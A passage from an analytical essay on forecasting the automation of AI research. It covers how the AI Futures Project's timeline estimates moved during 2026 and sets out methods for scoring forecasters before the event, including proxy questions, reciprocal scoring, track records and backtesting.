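| Research taste | A separate skill | Part of research work in general |
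| Unlimited computing power with the same staff | Limited progress | Unlimited progress |

Most of METR's choices are deliberately cautious and lead to later dates, but the one in the last row leads to earlier dates. Lifland told Kwa that he found unlimited progress implausible. Kwa replied that the choice makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters.

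Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, so if the idea they share is wrong, both dates are wrong. Their agreement on a date before the late 2030s is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models would be.

A model can also fail because of a single bad input. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog gave the example of Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" model, which estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to train human-level AI. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing power. But she expected software efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, doubling every two and a half years. It improved by about 200% a year, doubling in under eight months. She had based the 30% figure mainly on one study of a single image-recognition task.

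### How the dates moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project first moved its dates later, then earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the current model, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. The authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
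|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the April revision. METR had improved its test and measured new models, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In the simple formula, the shorter doubling time makes Kokotajlo's date about 16 months earlier, and the lower requirement makes it six months earlier. Lifland's median became over a year and a half earlier without that second change, which also suggests that the doubling time mattered most.

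The authors described the August changes as slight, although both medians moved earlier by about half a year. The new dates aren't strictly comparable with the previous ones, because in August the group started assuming that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

The change in November was much larger. Lifland and colleagues now thought SAR, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. METR's study of Anthropic influenced them most, and they used it in several calculations.

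| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the new speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
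| Staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which makes their dates later. On the other hand, the authors admit that staff may overestimate their own uplift, which would make the dates too early. All the dates rest on evidence from Anthropic or on the same recent benchmark scores, so the six rows provide less support than they seem to.

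### The speed-up the model missed

The authors inferred from METR's study that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November at less than 4%. One miss proves little by itself, since a forecaster who makes 25 independent forecasts at 4% should expect one to come true. But this miss concerned the feedback from automation to progress, which is the main thing the model is for.

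Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the model's parameter values and its structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and were "unable to come to strong conclusions".

There are some clues in their August forecast, where Halstead warned that the model's data on computing power and staff dated from the previous December. He also warned that a rumoured backlog of improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI, could push progress in 2026 above the trend, and that the model made little allowance for this. The model assumed that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising by 15 points a year. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR found that the yearly rise in scores for Anthropic's models had gone from about 15 points to about 29 on Anthropic's own version of the index.

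The correction for Mythos Preview may have hidden the same change. The authors treated the model as a lucky jump above the old trend, which lengthened their doubling time for (uplift − 1) from two months to 3.5 months. If Mythos Preview was the start of a faster trend, the correction removed part of the evidence for the acceleration they later failed to predict.

The February 2027 date deserves the most caution. It comes only from simulations with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of the simulations were that fast, so the date comes from the extreme edge of the model's range. In a typical simulation that passed this filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the speed-up had a different cause, such as a large increase in computing power for experiments, the filter selected simulations that were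 fast for the wrong reason. Adding just one more data point to the filter, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, also moved the dates later.

The filter also treats a rough estimate as if it were certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance, and a report like METR's is five times as likely if the speed-up is really that large. The chance should then rise to

0.04 × 5 ÷ (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) = 17%

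To raise the probability from 4% to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if 1.7 is right as if it is wrong. So someone who now accepts 1.7 must think either that METR's evidence is extremely strong or that the model's 4% was a poor estimate. The second is more plausible, but it is also a reason to distrust dates from the same model.

### How solid is the new evidence?

As 凤凰网 notes, the published scores support the finding that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Readers are less able to check METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, or the figure of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project derived from that guess, because both depend much more on material that Anthropic removed.

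In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew the trend lines and found that one jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the published scores quite well. With METR's 80% figure, that would put AI's contribution at about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli raised a more basic problem in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli considered a gain of only sevenfold. In Redwood Research's formula, seven times the labour makes progress 2.9 times as fast, so Anthropic could lose 91% of its computing power for experiments and still progress as fast as it would without AI. By a similar argument, it would rather fire 98% of its researchers than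 give up its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. But the question compares new AI with slightly older AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The true uplift compared with having no AI must be higher, and Tadepalli also expects it to be, for other reasons.

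Tadepalli points to computing power for experiments, and also notes that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with its rivals even though its published results on research automation look less impressive than METR's account of Anthropic. If AI labour were now the main cause of progress, DeepMind should have fallen further behind.

Lifland and colleagues have a partial answer, because their extrapolation of research taste gives SAR in 2027 from the recent pace alone, whatever caused it. But the cause affects what happens next, because a speed-up from AI labour can compound as each new model speeds up work on the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that simply extending this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year, though she had not seen the material Anthropic removed.

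Other forecasters changed their forecasts in the same direction, but by less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised not to see something close to SAR by the end of 2028.

### What good revisions look like

The AI Futures Project had planned to publish updates about every quarter, so the fact that it made three revisions in one year reveals little about whether it responds well to evidence or has a poor model. The direction and size of the changes are more informative.

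A forecaster who makes full use of the available evidence can't predict the direction of the next revision. Suppose that before METR's report someone gave SAR in 2027 a 30% chance, and knew that a result like the real one would raise it to 55%. If they thought such a result was 20% likely, the other possible results would have to lower their forecast to an average of about 24%, because

0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 23.75% = 30%

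Someone who would have raised the forecast after a speed-up of 1.9 but would have explained away one of 1.1 is not using the evidence fairly. Tadepalli suspects that many people do this and calls their revisions "suspiciously asymmetric".

The AI Futures Project's revisions don't clearly favor one direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while he was working on *AI 2027*, and his dates moved later again during 2025. All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier, but if each direction is equally likely, three revisions in a row will all go the same way a quarter of the time.

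A run of revisions in one direction can also mean that a forecaster reacts too slowly. Mowshowitz thinks people should have made a large part of the November revision months earlier, because METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. Forecasters had some reason to wait, since a company's claims about itself are weaker evidence than an outside study. But the August forecast already mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste. Lifland responded with an increase of less than 10% in his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves.

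The size of revisions can be tested too. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p, revises it as news arrives, and ends at 1 or 0 when the question resolves. If the revisions are unpredictable, their variances add up to the variance of the outcome, so

expected total of the squared revisions = p(1 − p)

For a forecast of 20%, the total of the squared changes should average 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20% and up to 60% has a total of 0.48 before the event resolves, three times the expected amount. One such series could be bad luck, but if most of a forecaster's series look like this, the forecaster is overreacting to news.

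This test doesn't work on medians, because a median date naturally drifts later while nothing happens. It needs the probability of one fixed event, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, under an unchanged condition. The AI Futures Project keeps its old curves online, so readers can look up most of these probabilities, though the condition changed in August, which interrupts the series.

The "under 4%" forecast also does badly on this test. For a forecast that starts at 4%, the squared revisions should total about 0.04 on average. If its authors now think the speed-up is, say, 60% likely to have been real, this one revision adds 0.31, about eight times the expected total. At most one in 15 well-calibrated forecasts that start at 4% should ever reach 60%.

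The authors have also changed direction on how much speed-up to expect before full coding automation. Their December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than their previous model had, in significant part because it assumed less speed-up before that point. Eleven months later, they moved their forecasts earlier because of a speed-up that was very unlikely under the new model. Both changes may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but together they show that the range for the speed-up was too narrow.

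In August, Lifland had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model by moving his forecast later, partly because that had worked well with the previous model. But the next mistake the group found was in the opposite direction. It would have been better to spread the probability toward both earlier and later dates, since he didn't know which direction the mistakes would be in.

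## Scoring forecasters before the event happens

Someone who gives a median date of 2035 for automated AI research may have to wait nine years for a full score, but anyone who wants to use the forecast needs to know sooner whether to trust it. Organisers can get earlier results by asking near-term questions, paying forecasters to predict one another's answers, checking how well people forecast other things, or testing methods on past data. These substitutes can all expose careless forecasters, but they rely on the assumption that people who do well on them will also forecast the date well, which nobody can check until the milestone arrives.

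### Near-term questions

A proxy question resolves soon and has some connection to the distant event. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a group of proxies that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2030. The proxy is whether, by the end of 2027, an AI can complete at least half of a random sample of month-long research projects without help. The forecaster thinks a "yes" is 80% likely if automation is coming by 2030 and 30% likely if it isn't. The overall chance of a "yes" is

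0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

and after a "yes" the long-run forecast should rise to

(0.4 × 80%) ÷ 50% = 64%

After a "no" it should fall to 16%. A different proxy is whether AI will write at least 95% of the code at a leading company. That share is likely to get close to 100% even if automation later stalls, so the forecaster might give a "yes" a 95% chance if automation doesn't stall and an 85% chance if it does.

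| Proxy | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long research projects | 50% | 64% | 16% | 0.058 |
| 95% of code | 89% | 43% | 18% | 0.006 |

The last column gives a simple way to choose between proxies. By this measure, the research projects question is about ten times as informative as the code question, because the code question will probably resolve "yes" and change almost nothing.

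Overlap between proxies matters just as much. If three proxies as good as the first all resolve "yes" for unrelated reasons, the forecast should rise from 40% to 93%. If all three depend on the same advance in AI reasoning, it should rise only to 64%.

The wording of questions also needs care. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, points out that even computing power per dollar is ambiguous. If an AI company raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays it back to them for chips and data centres, it is unclear what the computing power really cost. The essay suggests combining several overlapping questions into an index, which depends less on any one definition. Such an index should count as one proxy, however many questions it contains.

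Another useful design is to pair an easier task with a harder one. Cotra's predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* do this for five areas, including logistics, video and game design. The two tasks give a rough idea of how far AI got in each area, rather than only whether it passed a single threshold.

### Right on the proxy, wrong on the date

A forecaster can predict every proxy correctly and still get the date of automation wrong. Naam calculates that the tasks AI could handle in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as those it could handle in real work at OpenAI, at the same 80% success rate. That is nearly seven doublings, or more than two years if task length doubles every four months. Someone who correctly predicted the scores on METR's tests but overlooked such a gap would expect automation much too early.

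Forecasters need further assumptions to turn even a good measurement of a proxy into a date. At the pace that the AI Futures Project measured in February 2026, the takeoff in *AI 2027* would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the group expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, which, leaving aside any acceleration from automation, would delay the takeoff further.

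Proxies may also fail to distinguish between forecasters who disagree about the date. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey as a way to track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*, in which automated research leads to a surge in AI's abilities. But respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as everyone else.

A proxy score tests only part of a forecaster's reasoning. In the example above, it tests the 50% chance of a "yes" but not the 80% and 30% that connect the projects to the date. Another forecaster could also say 50% but plan to raise the long-run forecast only to 45% after a "yes". Both would get the same proxy score, even though they disagree about what the result means.

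Organisers can ask for these conditional forecasts in advance. If a forecaster says that a "yes" would raise their forecast to 64%, but leaves it at 40% after the answer turns out to be yes, readers can see that they didn't update as they said they would. This tests whether forecasters are consistent, but it doesn't show whether 64% was right.

AI systems could produce large numbers of conditional forecasts cheaply, but they may not be good at it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. The Institute is now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to get the true probability of each outcome with and without the change, which they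 can't do for the next four years of AI research.

### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters feedback on questions that may not resolve for decades. Organisers choose forecasters with strong records, divide them at random into two teams, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, and the results are available within days.

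*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might produce honest forecasts with an example in which three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Any shared answer is stable, including zero, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if they all know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, the other two can win only by doing it as well.

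The argument assumes that people who do the work will reach the same answer. This is doubtful for automated AI research, since Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model, but the dates by which they consider automation 90% likely span 40 years.

The effect of disagreement is easy to calculate. Suppose forecasters care about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π, and squared errors measure both. The best answer is then

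(α × own estimate + π × expected median of the others) ÷ (α + π)

A forecaster might give automation by 2030 a 60% chance but expect the other team to say 30%. If they care three times as much about winning the prize for matching the other team as about reporting their own belief, they should report 37.5%. This conflict doesn't arise in Karger and colleagues' formal model, which assumes that everyone's information is unbiased and that each person expects the others to be right on average.

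Their practical answer is to recruit people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. They also propose large teams, so that useful information is unlikely to stay private. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But that calculation doesn't apply to secrets inside AI companies. A researcher who has seen an unreleased model knows that the other team probably hasn't, and will get a better reciprocal score by ignoring what they saw.

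### What the experiments found

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures, less than four weeks ahead. They randomly divided participants into three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. One group competed on accuracy and another on closeness to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random. The table shows errors relative to the control group's average, so more negative numbers mean smaller errors.

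| Group | Median error | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring kept almost all of the benefit of paying for accuracy. It did slightly but significantly worse (−0.51 against −0.61) on a second measure, which used five percentiles from each forecast. That result means little, because the measure took the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, so people who honestly gave a wide range scored worse.

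The main limitation is that the superforecasters were competing for accuracy on questions that would resolve within weeks. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this is closer to scoring people against a trusted proxy for the truth than to having two groups predict each other. On a question about 2035, no one in the contest could be scored against the outcome for years.

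Karger and colleagues' second study had two teams, each of a dozen excellent forecasters, predict American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies or combinations. The teams converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues think still look good in hindsight. But reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for converging, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt.

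### Rewarding a shared mistake

The serious objection to reciprocal scoring for AI forecasts is that it rewards people for copying an error they know the other group will make. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. In a contest to predict their forecast, someone who thought the chance was 50% should have answered about 2.3%. That answer would have won the prize, but it would have had a Brier score of 0.95 once AI reached the standard.

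Recruiting people with excellent records doesn't solve this, because the superforecasters who gave the 2.3% had excellent records. Recruiting such people would help only if their skill on other subjects carried over to AI.

A safer use is to ask forecasters for both their own probability and their prediction of the other group's median. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one in this way. The gap between the two numbers shows how far forecasters think they are from the other group. A forecaster who says 60% and correctly predicts that the other group's median will be 30% at least knows that they disagree. Many AI researchers in the 2023 survey seemed not to know how much they disagreed with their colleagues.

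### Does a good record carry over?

Past accuracy is the best guide to future accuracy, but *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent skill from luck. Researchers have looked for faster ways to identify good forecasters. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), 1,194 people took cognitive tests and answered 36 forecasting questions. Organisers can use results from an earlier study to score such tests as people complete them, before any forecast resolves. But these scores can at best identify people who are good at the kind of question used to develop the tests.

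There is little evidence that short-range skill extends to long-range questions. According to *Hurdles*, Tetlock wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his early research had "declined toward chance five years out". His later study of nuclear weapons and borders found a Brier score of 0.07 for experts' 25-year forecasts, but this low score is weak evidence of skill because most of the events in that study were unlikely. If 8% of a set of events happen, someone who forecasts 8% for every event also scores about 0.07.

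Short-range tournaments may teach forecasters the wrong habit. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests that successful forecasters learn to expect slow change, which is usually right over a few months. But if a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, someone who always says 0% will score better than someone who correctly says 2% in any tournament that ends before it happens. If it happens in year 50, their total Brier scores, where lower is better, are 1.00 and 0.98, so the better forecaster is behind for 49 years and then finishes barely ahead.

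For AI timelines, it therefore matters whether forecasting skill carries over both from months to years and from politics to technology. AI forecasting systems provide a new test of whether it carries over from politics to technology.

### AI forecasters as a test

AI forecasting systems are programs, built on language models, that search for news, break a question into parts and combine several estimates. In its FutureEval contest, Metaculus compares a team of the ten best systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the table, a score below zero means the professionals did better. The intervals up to spring 2026 come from *FutureEval Spring Results*.

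| Season | AI team's score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. Based on the last interval in the table, which follows from that p-value, either team could be about six points better. Even so, the professionals' lead has clearly shrunk from 20 points. As individuals, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

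A second contest, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July 2026. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the contest in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

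Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some AI systems may mostly copy market prices. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it cites the Institute's own finding that one OpenAI model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the questions that came with a price from a prediction market or forecasting site. On those questions, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Copying a good price makes sense for forecasting an election, but no such price exists for the date of automated AI research.

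de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks that AI's main advantage is speed. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. That should help less with an event that has never happened.

Both human and AI forecasters do badly at predicting AI progress, which Alexander calls "a forecasting anomaly". He reports that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI had solved at least one by November, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90.

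This is evidence against relying on general forecasting skill for AI timelines, but the human and AI forecasts aren't independent. AI systems are trained on human writing, and many have access to human forecasts. If people underestimate AI, these systems are likely to do the same.

### Bad luck or bias?

Some experts Alexander mentions don't think there is a problem. Good forecasters who give many events a 5% chance should see about one in 20 happen. AI's results in mathematics, coding and science also share causes, so one unlucky forecast about the pace of progress can produce many misses.

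This is more convincing the more independent surprises there are. Suppose an unbiased group would underestimate progress half the time and a biased group nine times out of ten. A reader who starts 50% sure that forecasters are biased should be 85% sure after three independent underestimates, but only 64% sure if all three reflect a single event.

There are other reasons to suspect a bias. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas, so a group could be excellent on average and still be biased about AI. Forecasters also tend to expect slow change and to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, and both habits would bias their forecasts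 about AI.

Todd says he had corrected two of his own mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If he had merely been unlucky before, the corrections shouldn't have helped. But progress sped up in 2026, so anyone who raised their forecasts for any reason would have looked more accurate.

Bias is the more likely explanation for the misses on benchmarks and mathematics, though its size is unknown. A small correction would be reasonable. Doubling the odds turns a 5% forecast into 9.5%, which improves the expected Brier score if the true chance is above about 7%. Applying the same correction to the date of automated AI research would be much harder to justify. Forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress on tasks with clear answers, but that doesn't show they underestimate it for choosing experiments or managing a research programme.

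A good general forecasting record is a reason to expect careful reasoning from someone, but not to prefer their date for the automation of AI research. A record on AI questions is more relevant, but the outcomes of those questions share so many causes that organisers should change the weight they give each forecaster only slowly.

### Testing on past data

The quickest way to test forecasters is to ask them questions whose answers are already known, which can produce thousands of results in a day. A website can show people old questions and hide what happened. This works for an obscure election, but nobody who follows AI can forecast as if it were 2021 without thinking of ChatGPT.

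AI systems have the same problem, because their training data may include the outcome, or their web searches may find pages written or updated after the event. Telling a model to ignore such information is not a reliable fix.

A small leak can improve a model's score by as much as the gap between two models. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.134. If GPT-5 had known the answers to one in ten of the questions, and had been no better on the rest, it would also have scored 0.134.

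Bosse and colleagues reduced the risk of leaks by having AI collect the evidence in October 2025, before most of the answers were known. They could then give the same notes to newer models. This prevents leaks through web searches, but the training data of a model trained after the events could still include the answers. Only old models are certain to avoid this problem, and they are weaker forecasters. A developer could train a powerful new model entirely on old text, but its designers would still know which methods had worked since.

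Knowledge of past results leaks into statistical models of AI progress through their designers. Someone who builds a model in 2026 knows that software efficiency improved quickly and will choose assumptions that fit. Suppose a researcher tries 20 useless rules, each with an independent 5% chance of matching the past by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will match, and if the researcher publishes only that one, it will look like a discovery.

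Past data also contain no case of AI taking over AI research. Testing a model on data up to 2024 can show whether it extends trends in computing power and benchmark scores sensibly, but not whether it is right about how automation feeds back into progress, which the AI Futures Model got wrong in 2026.

### A scheme for automated AI research

A tournament could combine these methods, because they fail in different ways. Forecasters would start by giving a full curve for one milestone, such as SAR, with judges appointed in advance. At the end of each year, the organisers would score the part of the curve up to that date. Each January, they would also ask roughly ten proxy questions. Good questions would cover measures that companies seldom publish, such as how often people have to intervene in long projects. Each forecaster would state in advance how a "yes" or "no" to each question would change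 their curve.

| Part | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly score on the curve | The only direct test of the date | Favours late dates until the milestone arrives |
| Proxy questions | Results within a year on the causes of automation | Whether those causes lead to automation when the forecaster expects |
| Stated revisions | A check that people follow their own reasoning | Whether the reasoning is right |
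| Predictions of another team's median | A reason to work hard on distant questions, and a map of disagreement | Whether the other team is right |
| Record on AI questions | Weights for combining people's forecasts | Whether skill carries over to the date |
| Tests on past data | A way to reject broken models and AI systems before they enter | How a method handles the feedback from automation |

The organisers should publish these results separately. A single total would let someone make up for poor forecasts by guessing well what others think. For the same reason, the reciprocal part should carry only a small prize and not affect anyone's weight.

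They should also pay the prizes every year. As *Hurdles* points out, a reward for correctly predicting enormous wealth from AI is worth little to someone who already has that wealth. A prize paid only after AI research is automated could have the same problem, giving people too little reason to think hard about early dates.

AI can help write and resolve the questions. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions their system wrote were sound and that it resolved about 95% correctly. A person needed 13 minutes on average to check an answer, so checking ten proxies by hand would take just over two hours.

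The organisers could combine the forecasts into one curve by letting people's records determine a share n/(n + 30) of the weights and dividing the rest equally. The n is the effective number of independent AI questions, and the 30 is a judgement about how quickly to trust a record. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about five independent ones, so after the first year the records would determine about 15% of the weights. Adding more questions about that year could never raise the share above 25%. Raising it further would require results from several years, and by then some of the earliest dates forecast today will have passed.
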